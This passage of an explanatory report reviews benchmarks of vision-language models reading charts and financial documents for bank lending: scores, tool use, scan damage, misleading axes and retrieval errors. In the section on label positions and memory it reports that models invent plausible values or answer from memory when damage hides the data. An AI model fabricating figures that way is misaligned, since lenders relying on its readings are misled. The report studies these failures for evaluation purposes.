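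In a second experiment, 12 participants corrected the trained model's readings on real charts. They first marked points on the axis, and software then drew each extracted value on the chart as a marker that they could drag into place. An experimenter let them move on only when every marker was accurate to the pixel. They took about 33 seconds on a chart with 15 values and 31 seconds on one with six. The times were close because most of the work was marking the axis. At that speed, a bank could check every unlabelled chart it relies on in a loan file.

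ParseBench (2026) tests a related task on documents closer to a lender's. According to Garre and colleagues, its chart section has 568 pages from finance and insurance PDFs and 4,864 checks. A system converts the whole page, and software then checks whether the output preserves the values in the bar, line, pie and combination charts. The best score as of July 2026 was 65 per cent, with a default tolerance of 1 per cent. That tolerance is strict for a bar with no value label. For last year's EBITDA, it allows an error of 1,020, but a reader accurate to two pixels could be off by 2,000. An estimate that fails a check on an unlabelled chart may therefore still be reasonable.

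### Chartography

Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI avoid this problem in their test, Chartography, by setting the tolerance separately for each chart. The test has 100 tasks, each written by someone who works in the relevant field and checked by three other experts. Ten are from finance and investing, and most of the others are from engineering, manufacturing, medicine and the sciences. The charts include survival curves, contour maps and candlestick charts, which show the opening, closing, highest and lowest price of a security in each period.

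For 51 of the tasks, including four of the finance tasks, the expert set a range of acceptable answers. A reader might be able to place a wind speed on a contour map only between 140 and 150 miles per hour, but could read a child's growth chart with fine gridlines to within half a centimetre. Another 25 tasks have an exact number as the answer, and 24 ask for an item, a set or a ranking. A model must get every part of a multi-part question right.

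In July 2026 the team tested 18 models, many of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 30 configurations. Each configuration received the question and the image, with no tools, 20 times per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash marked each configuration's 2,000 answers against the expert's answers, without seeing the charts. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 45.0 per cent at its highest effort. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.8 per cent at its highest effort, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 9.0 per cent.

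The median chart image has 0.66 million pixels, which would usually fit within even the older Claude limit, so shrinking the images probably caused few of the errors.

#### What the models got wrong

A common failure was to find the right curve but misjudge its height. Some models read a peak two gridlines too low, and others read the right curve at the wrong point. The team suspects several causes, such as misjudging the interval between axis marks or shifting the reading towards the nearest printed label.

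Models also missed thin or faint features. One task used a Sankey diagram, in which the width of a band shows the size of a flow, such as money moving between sectors. Every model found the largest flow into one sector and missed three thinner ones beside it. Models got some of their lowest scores on three-dimensional surface plots, because they did not use the gridlines that let people read depth.

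Other errors came from not knowing the conventions of a field. In one engineering task, the flow was below the range of the plotted curve. Engineers use the lowest plotted value in that case, but many models extended the curve. Financial charts have conventions too. A red candlestick usually means a falling price on a Western chart and a rising price on a Chinese one.

Models often used the right method but got the wrong answer because they misread a single value. These errors are hard to catch by checking the explanation, since its formula and steps are correct. More reasoning helped, but not reliably. Of the 12 models tested at both levels of reasoning, 11 scored higher with more, and the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 14.1 to 29.6 per cent. But Garre and colleagues read the reasoning and found that models often reasoned at length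 from a misread value without going back to the chart.

#### What 45 per cent means

The score doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol misreads charts at work, because the team tried candidate tasks on frontier models and kept only those that at least one model failed in a meaningful way. As an invented example, suppose the team had started with 1,000 questions and every model had answered the same 900 correctly. Those 900 would have been dropped, and a model that scored 45 per cent on the remaining 100 would have answered 945 of the original 1,000 correctly, or 94.5 per cent.

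Models also failed some tasks by very small margins. In one task, the model must give the median height of a four-year-old girl, and the accepted range is 100 to 101 centimetres. A model answered 101.5 and failed, though this was half a per cent above the paper's answer of 101.0. An error of that size in the borrower's EBITDA would be 600, which few lenders would mind. Surge AI's launch post gives the answer as 100.5, which differs from the paper's answer by 0.5 centimetres, as much as the model's answer did.

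The team reports a score of 45.0 with a margin of 1.1 points. That margin reflects only how much the score varies when the model repeats the same 100 questions. A different set of 100 similar questions could move the score by up to about ten points in either direction. The uncertainty is much larger for the finance tasks alone, because each one is worth ten points of the finance score.

### Newer models, and the effect of tools

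Scores rose quickly after July. By late November 2026, Surge AI's public leaderboard, *Benchmarks*, listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.6 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 71.0. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, and the company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 73.4 per cent without tools.

A difference of two or three points is not enough to rank these models, because scores can vary as much between testers as between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 66.3 per cent on Surge AI's leaderboard and 64.4 per cent on Anthropic's page.

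The rise since July is far too large for such differences to explain, but better chart reading may not fully explain it either. The tasks and their answers have been public since then, and some could have entered the training data of later models. The screening also puts the models the team used for it at a disadvantage to later ones, because a model that failed a task once is likely to fail it again.

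Tools made an even bigger difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives scores for three Claude models with and without an image-cropping tool and an environment for running code. The table lists these scores alongside the later ones. Anthropic ran the Claude tests in the table, and Surge AI ran the others.

| Model | Date of score | Without tools (%) | With cropping and code (%) |
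|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 17.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 29.6 | 83.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 36.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 45.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 64.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 71.0 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | 71.6 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 73.4 | – |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 17.0 per cent without tools. With tools, it did better than any of the November models did without them, so it mostly lacked a way to measure rather than an understanding of the charts.

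The borrower's chart gives an idea of why. A patch of 28 pixels covers almost a tenth of the 300-pixel axis, or 14,000 on its scale, and the model has to estimate where inside that patch the bar ends. If it crops the area around the bar and enlarges it four times, each patch covers only 3,500. A short program can be more precise still, by checking the colour of every pixel in a column to find the row where the bar begins, locating the axis marks the same way, and calculating the value by exact proportion. Anthropic reports only the combined effect of cropping and code, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

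Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 scored much higher with tools than without them at the same or lower cost, which makes tools a better use of money than extra reasoning alone. A bank that sends charts to a model without tools may be giving up most of the accuracy it could get.

Even with tools, Claude Opus 5 failed about one in six of these deliberately difficult tasks. Code can find the top of a bar to the pixel, but it doesn't help a model that has picked the wrong bar or doesn't know the convention. It also can't correct a misleading axis.

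### Financial charts and unfamiliar charts

Chartography has only ten finance tasks, too few to judge well how models read financial charts. *FinChart-Bench* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with 7,016 questions about 1,200 real financial charts from 2015 to 2024. The questions are true-or-false, multiple-choice or open-ended. True-or-false and multiple-choice questions are weak tests of measurement, because guessing gets about half of the true-or-false questions right and a rough look at a chart may be enough to rule out the wrong options in a multiple-choice question.

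Even so, Shu and colleagues found that advanced models had significant trouble with spatial reasoning, which is needed to read an unlabelled chart. Many models also failed to follow instructions, which is a problem for a bank whose software requires a bare number. In some model families, an upgraded model did worse than its predecessor. A bank that has tested one version therefore can't assume that the next will read its charts at least as well, and should repeat the test before switching.

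High scores on public tests may also not carry over to new charts. CharXiv is a test built from 2,323 charts in scientific papers, and the best models now score above 90 per cent on it. Mercor, a data company, publishes results for both the original and its own extended version:

| Model | Original CharXiv (%) | Mercor's version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1 | 82.9 |
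| GPT-5.4 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1 | 82.9 |

Qwen 3.8-Max got about 6 per cent of questions wrong on the original test and about 17 per cent wrong on Mercor's version. The original questions and answers have been public since 2024, so models may have learned some of them in training. Alternatively, Mercor's version may be harder or have more mistakes in its answers. The scores slightly favour the second explanation. The four models were 2.5 points apart on the original and only 0.2 points apart on the new version, and it would be a coincidence if each had memorised just enough to cancel out its lead. Mistakes in the answers could explain the whole drop, but probably not all of the 17 per cent that these models got wrong, because Muse Spark 1.1 scored 86.4 per cent on the same version.

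For a lender, the cause matters less than the size of the drop. Neither version consists of financial charts, so the lender has to measure a model's error rate on borrowers' slides to know it. It can do this without having anyone read charts by hand, because many annual reports plot revenue or earnings in the commentary and print the same figures in the accounts. The lender can give the model the chart, with any printed values removed, and compare its answer with the figures in the accounts.

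## Experiments that change the image to find the cause of errors

Removing the printed values from a chart and asking the same question again is a controlled experiment. The underlying data doesn't change, so if accuracy falls, the missing values are the likely cause. It is harder to infer a cause from ordinary scores, because a model may score lower on charts than on tables either because charts are harder to read or because the chart questions need harder arithmetic.

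He, Peng and colleagues used this design to show that errors are several times larger without labels. Other researchers have changed a table's format, the image's condition, or a chart's axes or underlying data.

### The same table as an image and as text

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on CFMME*, a Chinese-language financial test, gave four models the same questions about financial tables twice. Once the models received an image of the table, and once they received its HTML. The percentages of correct answers were:

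| Model | Image | HTML | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 59.09 | 66.67 | 7.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 65.90 | 76.51 | 10.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 61.36 | 75.76 | 14.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 68.18 | 78.03 | 9.85 |

Both versions require the same financial knowledge and arithmetic, so the gap measures how much worse a model does when it has to read the table from an image. The gap includes errors in both copying and binding, because HTML provides the characters and marks each cell's row and column.

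The percentages fit a set of 132 questions exactly, which would make the gaps 10 to 19 questions. All four models did worse with the image than with the HTML, but the gaps are too small to tell which model lost the most accuracy. If so, the best model got 42 questions wrong from the image and 29 from the HTML, which means about 30 per cent of its errors came from reading the image. The rest had other causes, such as misunderstood financial terms or faulty reasoning, and a lender would still face those errors if the borrower sent a spreadsheet.

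Chen and colleagues also rotated the images for 790 questions about tables, candlestick charts, shareholding diagrams and other charts:

| Rotation | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.80 | 44.22 | 52.57 | 54.94 |
| 90° | 31.01 | 31.77 | 42.53 | 41.27 |
| 180° | 32.53 | 31.39 | 41.90 | 43.29 |
| 270° | 31.77 | 30.89 | 42.15 | 43.04 |

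Every rotation lowered every model's score by 10 to 14 points. The effect on reading is probably larger, because 505 of the questions are multiple-choice and a model that can't read the page still gets some of them right by guessing. The orientation itself seems to be the problem. Turning a page sideways also changes its shape, which could change how the software resizes it, but the models did about as badly on upside-down pages, which keep their shape. A bank can avoid the problem by having software turn pages upright first.

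### Scanning faults and typing errors

*CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ChartQA charts damaged in ten ways, each at three levels of severity. To set the levels, the researchers showed damaged charts to 42 volunteers, who started with the worst version and moved to milder ones until they could read the chart. The medium level is the one at which the most volunteers succeeded. The hard level is the most severe one at which anyone did, so it is much worse than a typical scan.

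Six of the ten kinds of damage resemble faults in printing or scanning. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the two halves of ChartQA:

| Fault | Effect on the page | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, medium | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hard | GPT-4o, medium | GPT-4o, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Fading | contrast drops | 85.8 | 80.2 | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| Ink bleeding | strokes thicken and merge | 81.5 | 59.0 | 68.0 | 51.2 |
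| Ink holdout | strokes thin and break | 82.9 | 56.9 | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| Warping | the page bends | 79.8 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 49.4 |
| Paper texture | fibres show through | 84.2 | 39.4 | 66.7 | 33.2 |
| Speckle | dark and light specks | 57.8 | 36.6 | 41.4 | 28.9 |

Speckle did by far the most harm at the medium level, lowering both models' scores by about 30 points. Cleaning specks off a scan may therefore help more than restoring its contrast. The other four kinds of damage (poor focus, camera shake, shadows or glare, and a shifted, tilted image) are more like the faults in a phone photo. Severe camera shake was the worst of all, reducing Qwen2.5-VL's score to 16.2 per cent.

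Fading looks harmless partly because only about 2 per cent of the questions depended on colour. It could matter much more on a chart that distinguishes product lines only by colour. The scoring also accepts answers within 5 per cent of the correct value, so many single-digit errors count as correct. Most ChartQA images print their values, as *In-Depth and In-Breadth* (2025) points out, so these results mainly show how well models read text in degraded images, and are weaker evidence of how well they measure bars.

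Qwen2.5-VL still lost 2.3 points on average at the easy level of damage, where at least 90 per cent of the volunteers could read the images. Some models trained specially for charts lost far more. ChartInstruct, for example, fell from 66.6 to 38.4 per cent. The fine-tuned cheque readers had a similar weakness when the layout changed.

Moured and colleagues also tested errors in the question while leaving the image unchanged. Mild errors lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 5.9 points, more than mild damage to the image did. Replacing whole words did the most harm, but some replacements changed the question's meaning. In one question, "values in the More strict" became "valuable in the Widest strict", which a model can't reasonably be expected to answer correctly. A bank can avoid most of this problem by sending the same carefully worded question with every file.

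### Cut, inverted and double axes

A clean chart can also mislead. Suppose the borrower redraws its EBITDA chart with an axis that starts at 90,000 instead of 0. The axis still ends at 150,000 and is 300 pixels tall, so each pixel now represents 200.

| | Axis from 0 | Axis from 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's bar (102,000) | 204 pixels | 60 pixels |
| This year's bar (120,000) | 240 pixels | 150 pixels |
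| This year's height ÷ last year's | 1.18 | 2.5 |

A reader who uses the axis labels gets 90,000 + 60 × 200 = 102,000 for last year and 90,000 + 150 × 200 = 120,000 for this year, which is growth of 17.6 per cent. A reader who only compares the heights of the bars is misled into concluding that EBITDA grew by 150 per cent. The cut axis makes careful measurement more precise, because misplacing the top of a bar by two pixels changes its value by 400 instead of 1,000.

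Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether misleading charts change models' answers. They made 800 pairs of charts from real data, each with one faithful chart and one with a single misleading feature. The model got the same question about both charts, with seven ordered answers, which ran from "strong decrease" to "strong increase" for questions about trends. The prompt didn't hint that anything might be wrong.

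A model can misread the faithful chart too, so they counted only the extra error:

$$\text{Deception score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(|M_i - G_i| - |O_i - G_i|\big)$$

Here $G_i$ is the right answer for pair $i$, $O_i$ is the model's answer on the faithful chart, $M_i$ is its answer on the misleading one, and $N$ is the number of pairs. A score of 1 means the misleading feature moved answers an average of one option further from the truth.

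| Model | Cut axis | Inverted axis | Double axis | All eight features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.01 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 2.19 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 1.97 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.15 | 2.11 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 2.09 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

Inverted axes, on which larger values sit lower down, misled the models most. Mistaking a moderate increase for a moderate decrease moves the answer by four options, so scores around 2 mean that these models often got the direction wrong. Cut axes had a much smaller effect, and almost none on the two Gemini models. The double-axis charts plotted two series on different scales, which can make them falsely appear to move together, but this had little effect on most models. A lender may worry more about a model reading EBITDA off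 the revenue axis, which is a binding error rather than a misjudgment of whether two lines are related.

The choice of charts and questions can change such results. In the team's earlier, smaller study, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025), stretching or squashing a chart affected nine of ten models, but in the larger study it had a statistically significant effect on only one.

#### Attempts to restore accuracy

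Mahbub and colleagues had the models write down the chart's values and axis ranges before answering. This lowered the overall deception score for eight of ten models, including GPT-4o (from 0.50 to 0.26) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.10 to 0.02), but raised it slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one chart, Flash wrote that the axis was inverted but still answered based on how the line looked. On another, it wrote down a wrong value and reasoned from it.

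Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, published a more elaborate method in March 2026, with two paths. On the first path, software crops out the title, legend and axes, and a model inspects them for tricks without seeing the question. It might report that the axis starts at 15,000 and that the heights of the bars should be ignored. On the second path, OCR extracts the printed numbers. A final step compares the two reports and chooses an answer. On 305 questions about misleading charts, the results in per cent were:

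| Model | Correct alone | Correct with two paths | Fooled alone | Fooled with two paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.57 | 60.66 | 40.00 | 24.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training | – | 74.43 | – | 11.15 |
| o4-mini | 55.08 | 71.80 | 34.43 | 18.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.21 | 71.67 | 20.98 | 13.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.49 | 81.31 | 19.34 | 9.51 |

"Fooled" means the model chose the wrong answer that the misleading feature suggests. The method roughly halved such errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro but did not restore normal accuracy. In a separate comparison without extra training, the model got 94.26 per cent right on 122 ordinary charts and 68.03 per cent on 122 misleading ones. The two sets contain different charts, so harder questions may explain some of the gap.

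The gain for Qwen3-VL-8B before training may also be about 9 points rather than 15, because the unaided model scored 52.13 per cent instead of 45.57 when Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately. In the same experiment, OCR alone scored 46.89 per cent, lower than the unaided model. Without the layout, a list of numbers doesn't show which are axis labels and which are data.

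### Answers from label positions and from memory

A model can transcribe every label on an image correctly and still attach one to the wrong thing. *TerraArt* (November 2026) shows this with some of the newest models. The researchers moved the labels on 70 pairs of labelled fields so that their placement conflicted with the right answer. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 99 to 59 per cent and GPT-6 Luna's from 82 to 21. Nine of the 12 models in the main comparison scored below chance on the conflicting versions. Models that couldn't read the labels would score at about chance, so these nine were probably choosing the nearer label. On a crowded slide, a value printed closer to a neighbouring bar than to its own could cause the same error.

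Models can sometimes answer correctly without using the image. Moured and colleagues sent models a black picture with each ChartQA question, and Qwen2.5-VL still got about 12 per cent right. Some correct answers came from general knowledge, such as that heart disease is the major cause of death in the United States. Others were guesses that fell within the 5 per cent tolerance. In *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026), seven models lost only 10 to 26 percentage points when the researchers removed the charts, although those questions were multiple choice.

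Models also tend to answer when damage has hidden the information they need. When Moured and colleagues shifted a chart to move the relevant part out of view, models typically invented a plausible value, guessed by arithmetic or relied on what they had learned in training. *Losing the Plot* (2025) also reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet invented values when shown damaged and partly covered charts.

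#### Changing the data behind a familiar chart

A direct way to test for memory is to change the data and keep the question. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, rebuilt charts from three public tests as computer code, changed the numbers in ten different ways and calculated the new answers. They also redrew each chart with its original data, to check that redrawing alone didn't make it harder. On charts from ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three for the leading models, the percentages of correct answers were:

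| Model | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 70.4 | 52.9 |

Redrawing the charts made little difference, but new data lowered these models' scores by 15 to 20 points. The drop was much smaller on ChartQA, where GPT-5.4 fell from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent, and on CharXiv GPT-5.4's score rose slightly.

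Memory may explain the drop on ChartMuseum, since the original charts are public. But new numbers can also make a chart harder to read, for example by bringing two lines close together. Jiang and colleagues found that failures were most common when the new data required a different way of reading the chart, which suggests that memory isn't the only cause. They separate "stale" answers, which repeat the answer to the original chart and so point to memory, from wrong answers that are new.

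Restated accounts pose the same risk for a bank. Suppose a famous company reported an operating profit of 5.2 billion last year, then found an accounting error. This year's report corrects that figure to 4.7 billion and gives a profit of 5.4 billion for this year. The model may have seen the 5.2 billion figure many times in training but never the corrected one. If it writes 5.2 billion, profit growth comes out at 3.8 per cent instead of 14.9 per cent. A reviewer who checks the number against last year's report will find that it matches. The risk is lower for the private borrower's accounts, because the model has probably never seen them.

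No one appears to have published a test that alters a printed figure in a famous company's accounts and measures how often models answer with the original figure. A bank could run one fairly cheaply. It would change a figure and every total that depends on it, ask the model for that figure, and then do the same with an obscure company's accounts. If the model made more mistakes with the famous company's accounts, and those mistakes repeated the original figure, the likely cause would be the model's memory of the original accounts.

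### Whether more reasoning repairs a bad reading

Longer reasoning can catch an arithmetic error or a value that doesn't fit with its neighbours, but it can't recover detail that the model never received. The results in Chartography fit this, since more reasoning raised most scores by a few points but often left the first misread value in place. Garre and colleagues also found the gains uneven and expensive. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 10.0 points, while Grok 4.5 lost 0.6. Raising a score from about 40 to 45 per cent multiplied the cost per attempt several times, and some models wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer and still did worse than cheaper ones.

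Chen and colleagues tested an "Instruct" version of each Qwen3-VL model and a "Thinking" version that reasons at length. On upright table images, the Thinking versions scored almost 7 points higher. On rotated images, which the models could barely read, the difference ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points and averaged about zero. Alibaba trained the two versions separately, so the gain on tables may not be due to reasoning alone.

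Giving the model a magnified crop of the image can work better, depending on the model and the error. In *TerraArt*, a crop raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on the conflicting labels to 99 per cent, but it did not remove the drop in accuracy for GPT-6 Luna or either of the Claude models tested. Zhang and colleagues found that adding crops cut Qwen3-VL-8B's ordinary errors from 20.66 to 15.41 per cent of questions, but errors caused by the misleading feature stayed at 27.21 per cent.

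## Tests on whole documents and complete analyst tasks

A lender usually has a whole loan file, so a model has to find the right page, read the figure and often calculate something from it. A mistake at any of these steps makes the final answer wrong, and a test that marks only the final answer can't show which step failed.

Tang, E and colleagues (2026), in *FinMMDocR*, give an example from a research report on China's soybean imports. The text on pages 1 and 19 puts imports at 10 million tons in April and 12 million in May. A pie chart on page 15 gives Brazil 71 per cent of imports, the United States 21 and other countries 8. The problem assumes that tariffs cut the US share by 60 per cent and that Brazil gains whatever the United States loses. It then asks how much Brazil would supply over the two months. The US share falls by 12.6 points, Brazil's rises to 83.6 per cent, and 83.6 per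 cent of 22 million is 18.39 million tons. The table adds three invented mistakes:

| Step that fails | What the model does | Answer (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.39 |
| Finding | uses last year's imports of 20 million tons, from another page | 16.72 |
| Reading | swaps the US and Brazilian slices of the pie | 13.99 |
| Calculating | cuts the US share to 60 per cent of its old level instead of by 60 per cent | 17.47 |

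All three wrong answers look reasonable and score zero. A better search tool would correct only the first, and sharper images might correct only the second.

If a right answer requires every step to succeed, the score is a product:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{read, once found}) \times P(\text{calculate, once read})$$

Suppose one system finds the right pages 70 per cent of the time and succeeds at each of the other steps 99 per cent of the time. Another finds the right pages 99 per cent of the time but reads them correctly only 70 per cent of the time. Both score 68.6 per cent, but a bank would have to fix a different step in each.

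Errors also accumulate when a task needs several numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied 98.59 per cent of numbers correctly from single pages. If it were equally accurate on each of five numbers, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right about 93 per cent of the time.

### Problems that span a long report

The test by Tang and colleagues has 1,200 problems, half in Chinese and half in English, on 837 documents. The documents average 50.8 pages and include company filings, research reports and papers on futures. The problems require an average of 5.3 figures and 5.7 calculation steps, and 65 per cent require evidence from more than one page. An answer passes if it is within 0.2 per cent of the correct value, which catches most of the mistakes that a 5 per cent tolerance lets through.

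The models wrote their calculations as computer code. Some received images of the pages and others received text from Tesseract, a conventional OCR program. Five of the models that the team tested both ways scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Page images | OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 58.00 | 47.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 37.00 | 48.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 27.42 | 53.83 |
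| GPT-4o | 17.17 | 22.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.67 | 29.08 |

These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. They are more useful for comparing tasks. Llama 4 Maverick kept 96.92 per cent of the marked facts when it transcribed single financial pages, which put it among the best in that test. It solved fewer than 3 per cent of the problems when given images of whole documents. The two tests differ in many ways, but a bank can't infer a model's score on one from its score on the other.

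Of the ten models tested on both page images and OCR text, only o4-mini-high did better with images. This is surprising, because OCR loses the bars and lines of a chart. The likely reason is that so many page images overloaded the models. To fit the models' limits, the team merged pages for most models and reduced the resolution for some, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

Every model in the table did worse on problems that needed more figures. GPT-4o, working from images, solved 26.42 per cent of the problems that needed up to four figures and 6.90 per cent of those that needed five or more. o4-mini-high fell from 63.92 to 51.50 per cent. Document length had a less consistent effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about 10 points worse on documents of more than 30 pages, while o4-mini-high did slightly better on them.

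#### What went wrong in 100 failures

The team examined 100 of o4-mini-high's wrong answers by hand. One answer could contain several types of error, so the counts add up to more than 100:

| Type of error | Answers with this error |
|---|---|
| Failing to locate or extract information in the document | 78 |
| Choosing the wrong formula or line of reasoning | 44 |
| Misunderstanding the scenario or its assumptions | 33 |
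| Calculating incorrectly with the right formula | 5 |

Calculation errors are rare partly because a computer ran the code. The largest category combines two steps, so the 78 would include both a model that never found the pie chart and one that misread it.

Because the types overlap, fixing the most common one would correct fewer than 78 of the 100 wrong answers. If every wrong answer had at least one of the four errors, between 18 and 56 had only a document error. If the model found and read information perfectly, its score would therefore rise from 58 per cent to between about 66 and 82 per cent. A lender could not prevent the remaining errors with a better scanner.

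#### Searching for the pages first

Many systems search the document first and send the model only the pages that seem relevant. Tang and colleagues found that searching images of the pages worked better than searching text alone. Systems in which several agents searched and checked in stages took longer and did worse than a simple image search.

Searches based on the wording of the question often missed pages with figures that the question didn't mention. For example, if a lender asks for a borrower's ratio of debt to EBITDA, the search finds the page headed "Borrowings" and the income statement but can miss a note on lease obligations that the lender also counts as debt. The model then divides an incomplete debt total by the correct EBITDA. Later stages seldom checked what earlier ones had passed on, so they didn't recover the missing page.

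### The right table and the wrong row

Finding the right page doesn't guarantee that the model takes the right number from it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FinanceComplexQA*, tested this on 2,026 questions about 1,009 financial documents, with an average length of about 16 pages. They compared a simple text search called LightRAG, a search called PageIndex that preserves the structure of pages and tables, and two agents, Codex and Claude Code, that can plan, use tools and revise their answers. GPT-5-mini judged the answers. Some of the overall scores were:

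| System | Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | GPT-5.5 | 62.42 | 59.92 |
| PageIndex | GPT-5.4 | 72.15 | 66.90 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 69.29 | 69.20 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.01 | 69.39 |

PageIndex beat LightRAG by about 7 to 10 points even though it used an older GPT model. That fits the idea that keeping headings attached to their numbers helps, although a fair comparison would use the same model for both. On English company reports, which are the closest to a borrower's accounts, PageIndex scored 83.33 and beat both agents. It took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 47 for Codex with GPT-5.5. On government fiscal bulletins, PageIndex scored only 37.69, compared with 70.37 for Codex. A bank might therefore use PageIndex for ordinary accounts, where it is faster, and the agents for documents where PageIndex fails.

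Cheng and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many occurred after the system had already found relevant evidence. It had the right table but read the wrong row, or found a passage about the right company but missed the period. In questions that compared numbers, systems also:

- compared figures from periods that didn't match
- used the figure for the whole group instead of one division
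- dropped the minus sign from a cash flow
- confused a percentage change with a change in percentage points.

The first two are binding errors. The last is an interpretation error that can make a large difference. For example, a borrower's profit margin that rises from 10 to 12 per cent has gone up by 2 percentage points, or by 20 per cent.

The paper sorts the failures into five groups: wrong periods, units, denominators or signs; missing evidence; values detached from their headings; unsupported additions; and generic plans. It gives no count for any group, so it doesn't show which failures are most common. It also doesn't test image reading separately, because the team converted the documents into text, tables and captions.

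The scores should also be read with caution. In a second set of results, sorted by type of question, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 scored no higher than 62.63 on any type of Chinese question. Those scores can't average to the 76.01 in the table above, so the two sets must measure accuracy differently. When people reviewed samples of 50 questions and answers, the scores for correctness and completeness ranged from 92 on English investment reports to 0 on English fiscal bulletins. The paper suggests that some reference answers may need more careful calibration.

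### The same task with the reading removed

Giving the model the same task again with the numbers already written out can separate reading errors from calculation errors. Chauhan, Sinha and colleagues did this for Mercor in May 2026, in *AI can't read an investor deck*. Mercor sells evaluation data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that existing tests miss.

The team built 25 tasks from earnings reports, investor presentations, roadmap slides and fee schedules. Each had a single number as its answer, such as a margin or a growth rate. The model received an image of the page in one version and the same information as text in the other. As a control, the team also asked the questions with no document, and no model got more than one right, so the models weren't answering from memory.

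| Model | Right from text | Right from image | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 got 11 tasks wrong from the images and 7 wrong from the text, so errors in reading the images account for a net 4 of its 11 failures, or a little over a third. For the other two models, the share is just under half. These shares are somewhat higher than the roughly 30 per cent in the earlier comparison of table images with HTML, plausibly because Mercor's pages also contain charts. But they are based on differences of only four or five tasks, and a different set of 25 tasks could give quite different shares.

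Chauhan and colleagues found that on crowded pages the models often took a plausible value from the wrong chart or the wrong part of a chart, especially when the question didn't say where to look. When working with the text, they sometimes used the wrong operation, such as giving an absolute difference instead of a percentage change or inverting a ratio.

#### One failure, step by step

One of the 25 tasks uses a Fidelity chart of a "rising wedge", a pattern that some traders look for in share prices. It consists of two upward-sloping lines that converge, one above the price and one below. The task is to find the gap in dollars between the lines at the entry point, where the trader would open a position. The correct answer is $4.00.

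1. The model has to find the entry point on the chart. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the wrong point.
2. It has to read the height of the upper and lower lines at that point. GPT-5.4 probably went wrong here, because its final answer was close but outside the tolerance.
3. It has to subtract one from the other. All three models could do this, since they all answered $4.00 when they had the information as text.

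From the image, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered $4.00, GPT-5.4 answered $4.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered $2.00. The lines converge towards the right, so a reader who measured the gap too far along the chart would get $2.00 even with correct subtraction.

GPT-5.4's error is 7.5 per cent of the gap, but its readings may have been quite accurate. If it placed the upper line 15 cents too high and the lower line 15 cents too low, the gap would be 30 cents too wide. At a share price of $50, each reading would be off by only 0.3 per cent. Subtracting one reading from the other would have magnified the percentage error, as with the borrower's revenue and costs.

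### Questions from working professionals

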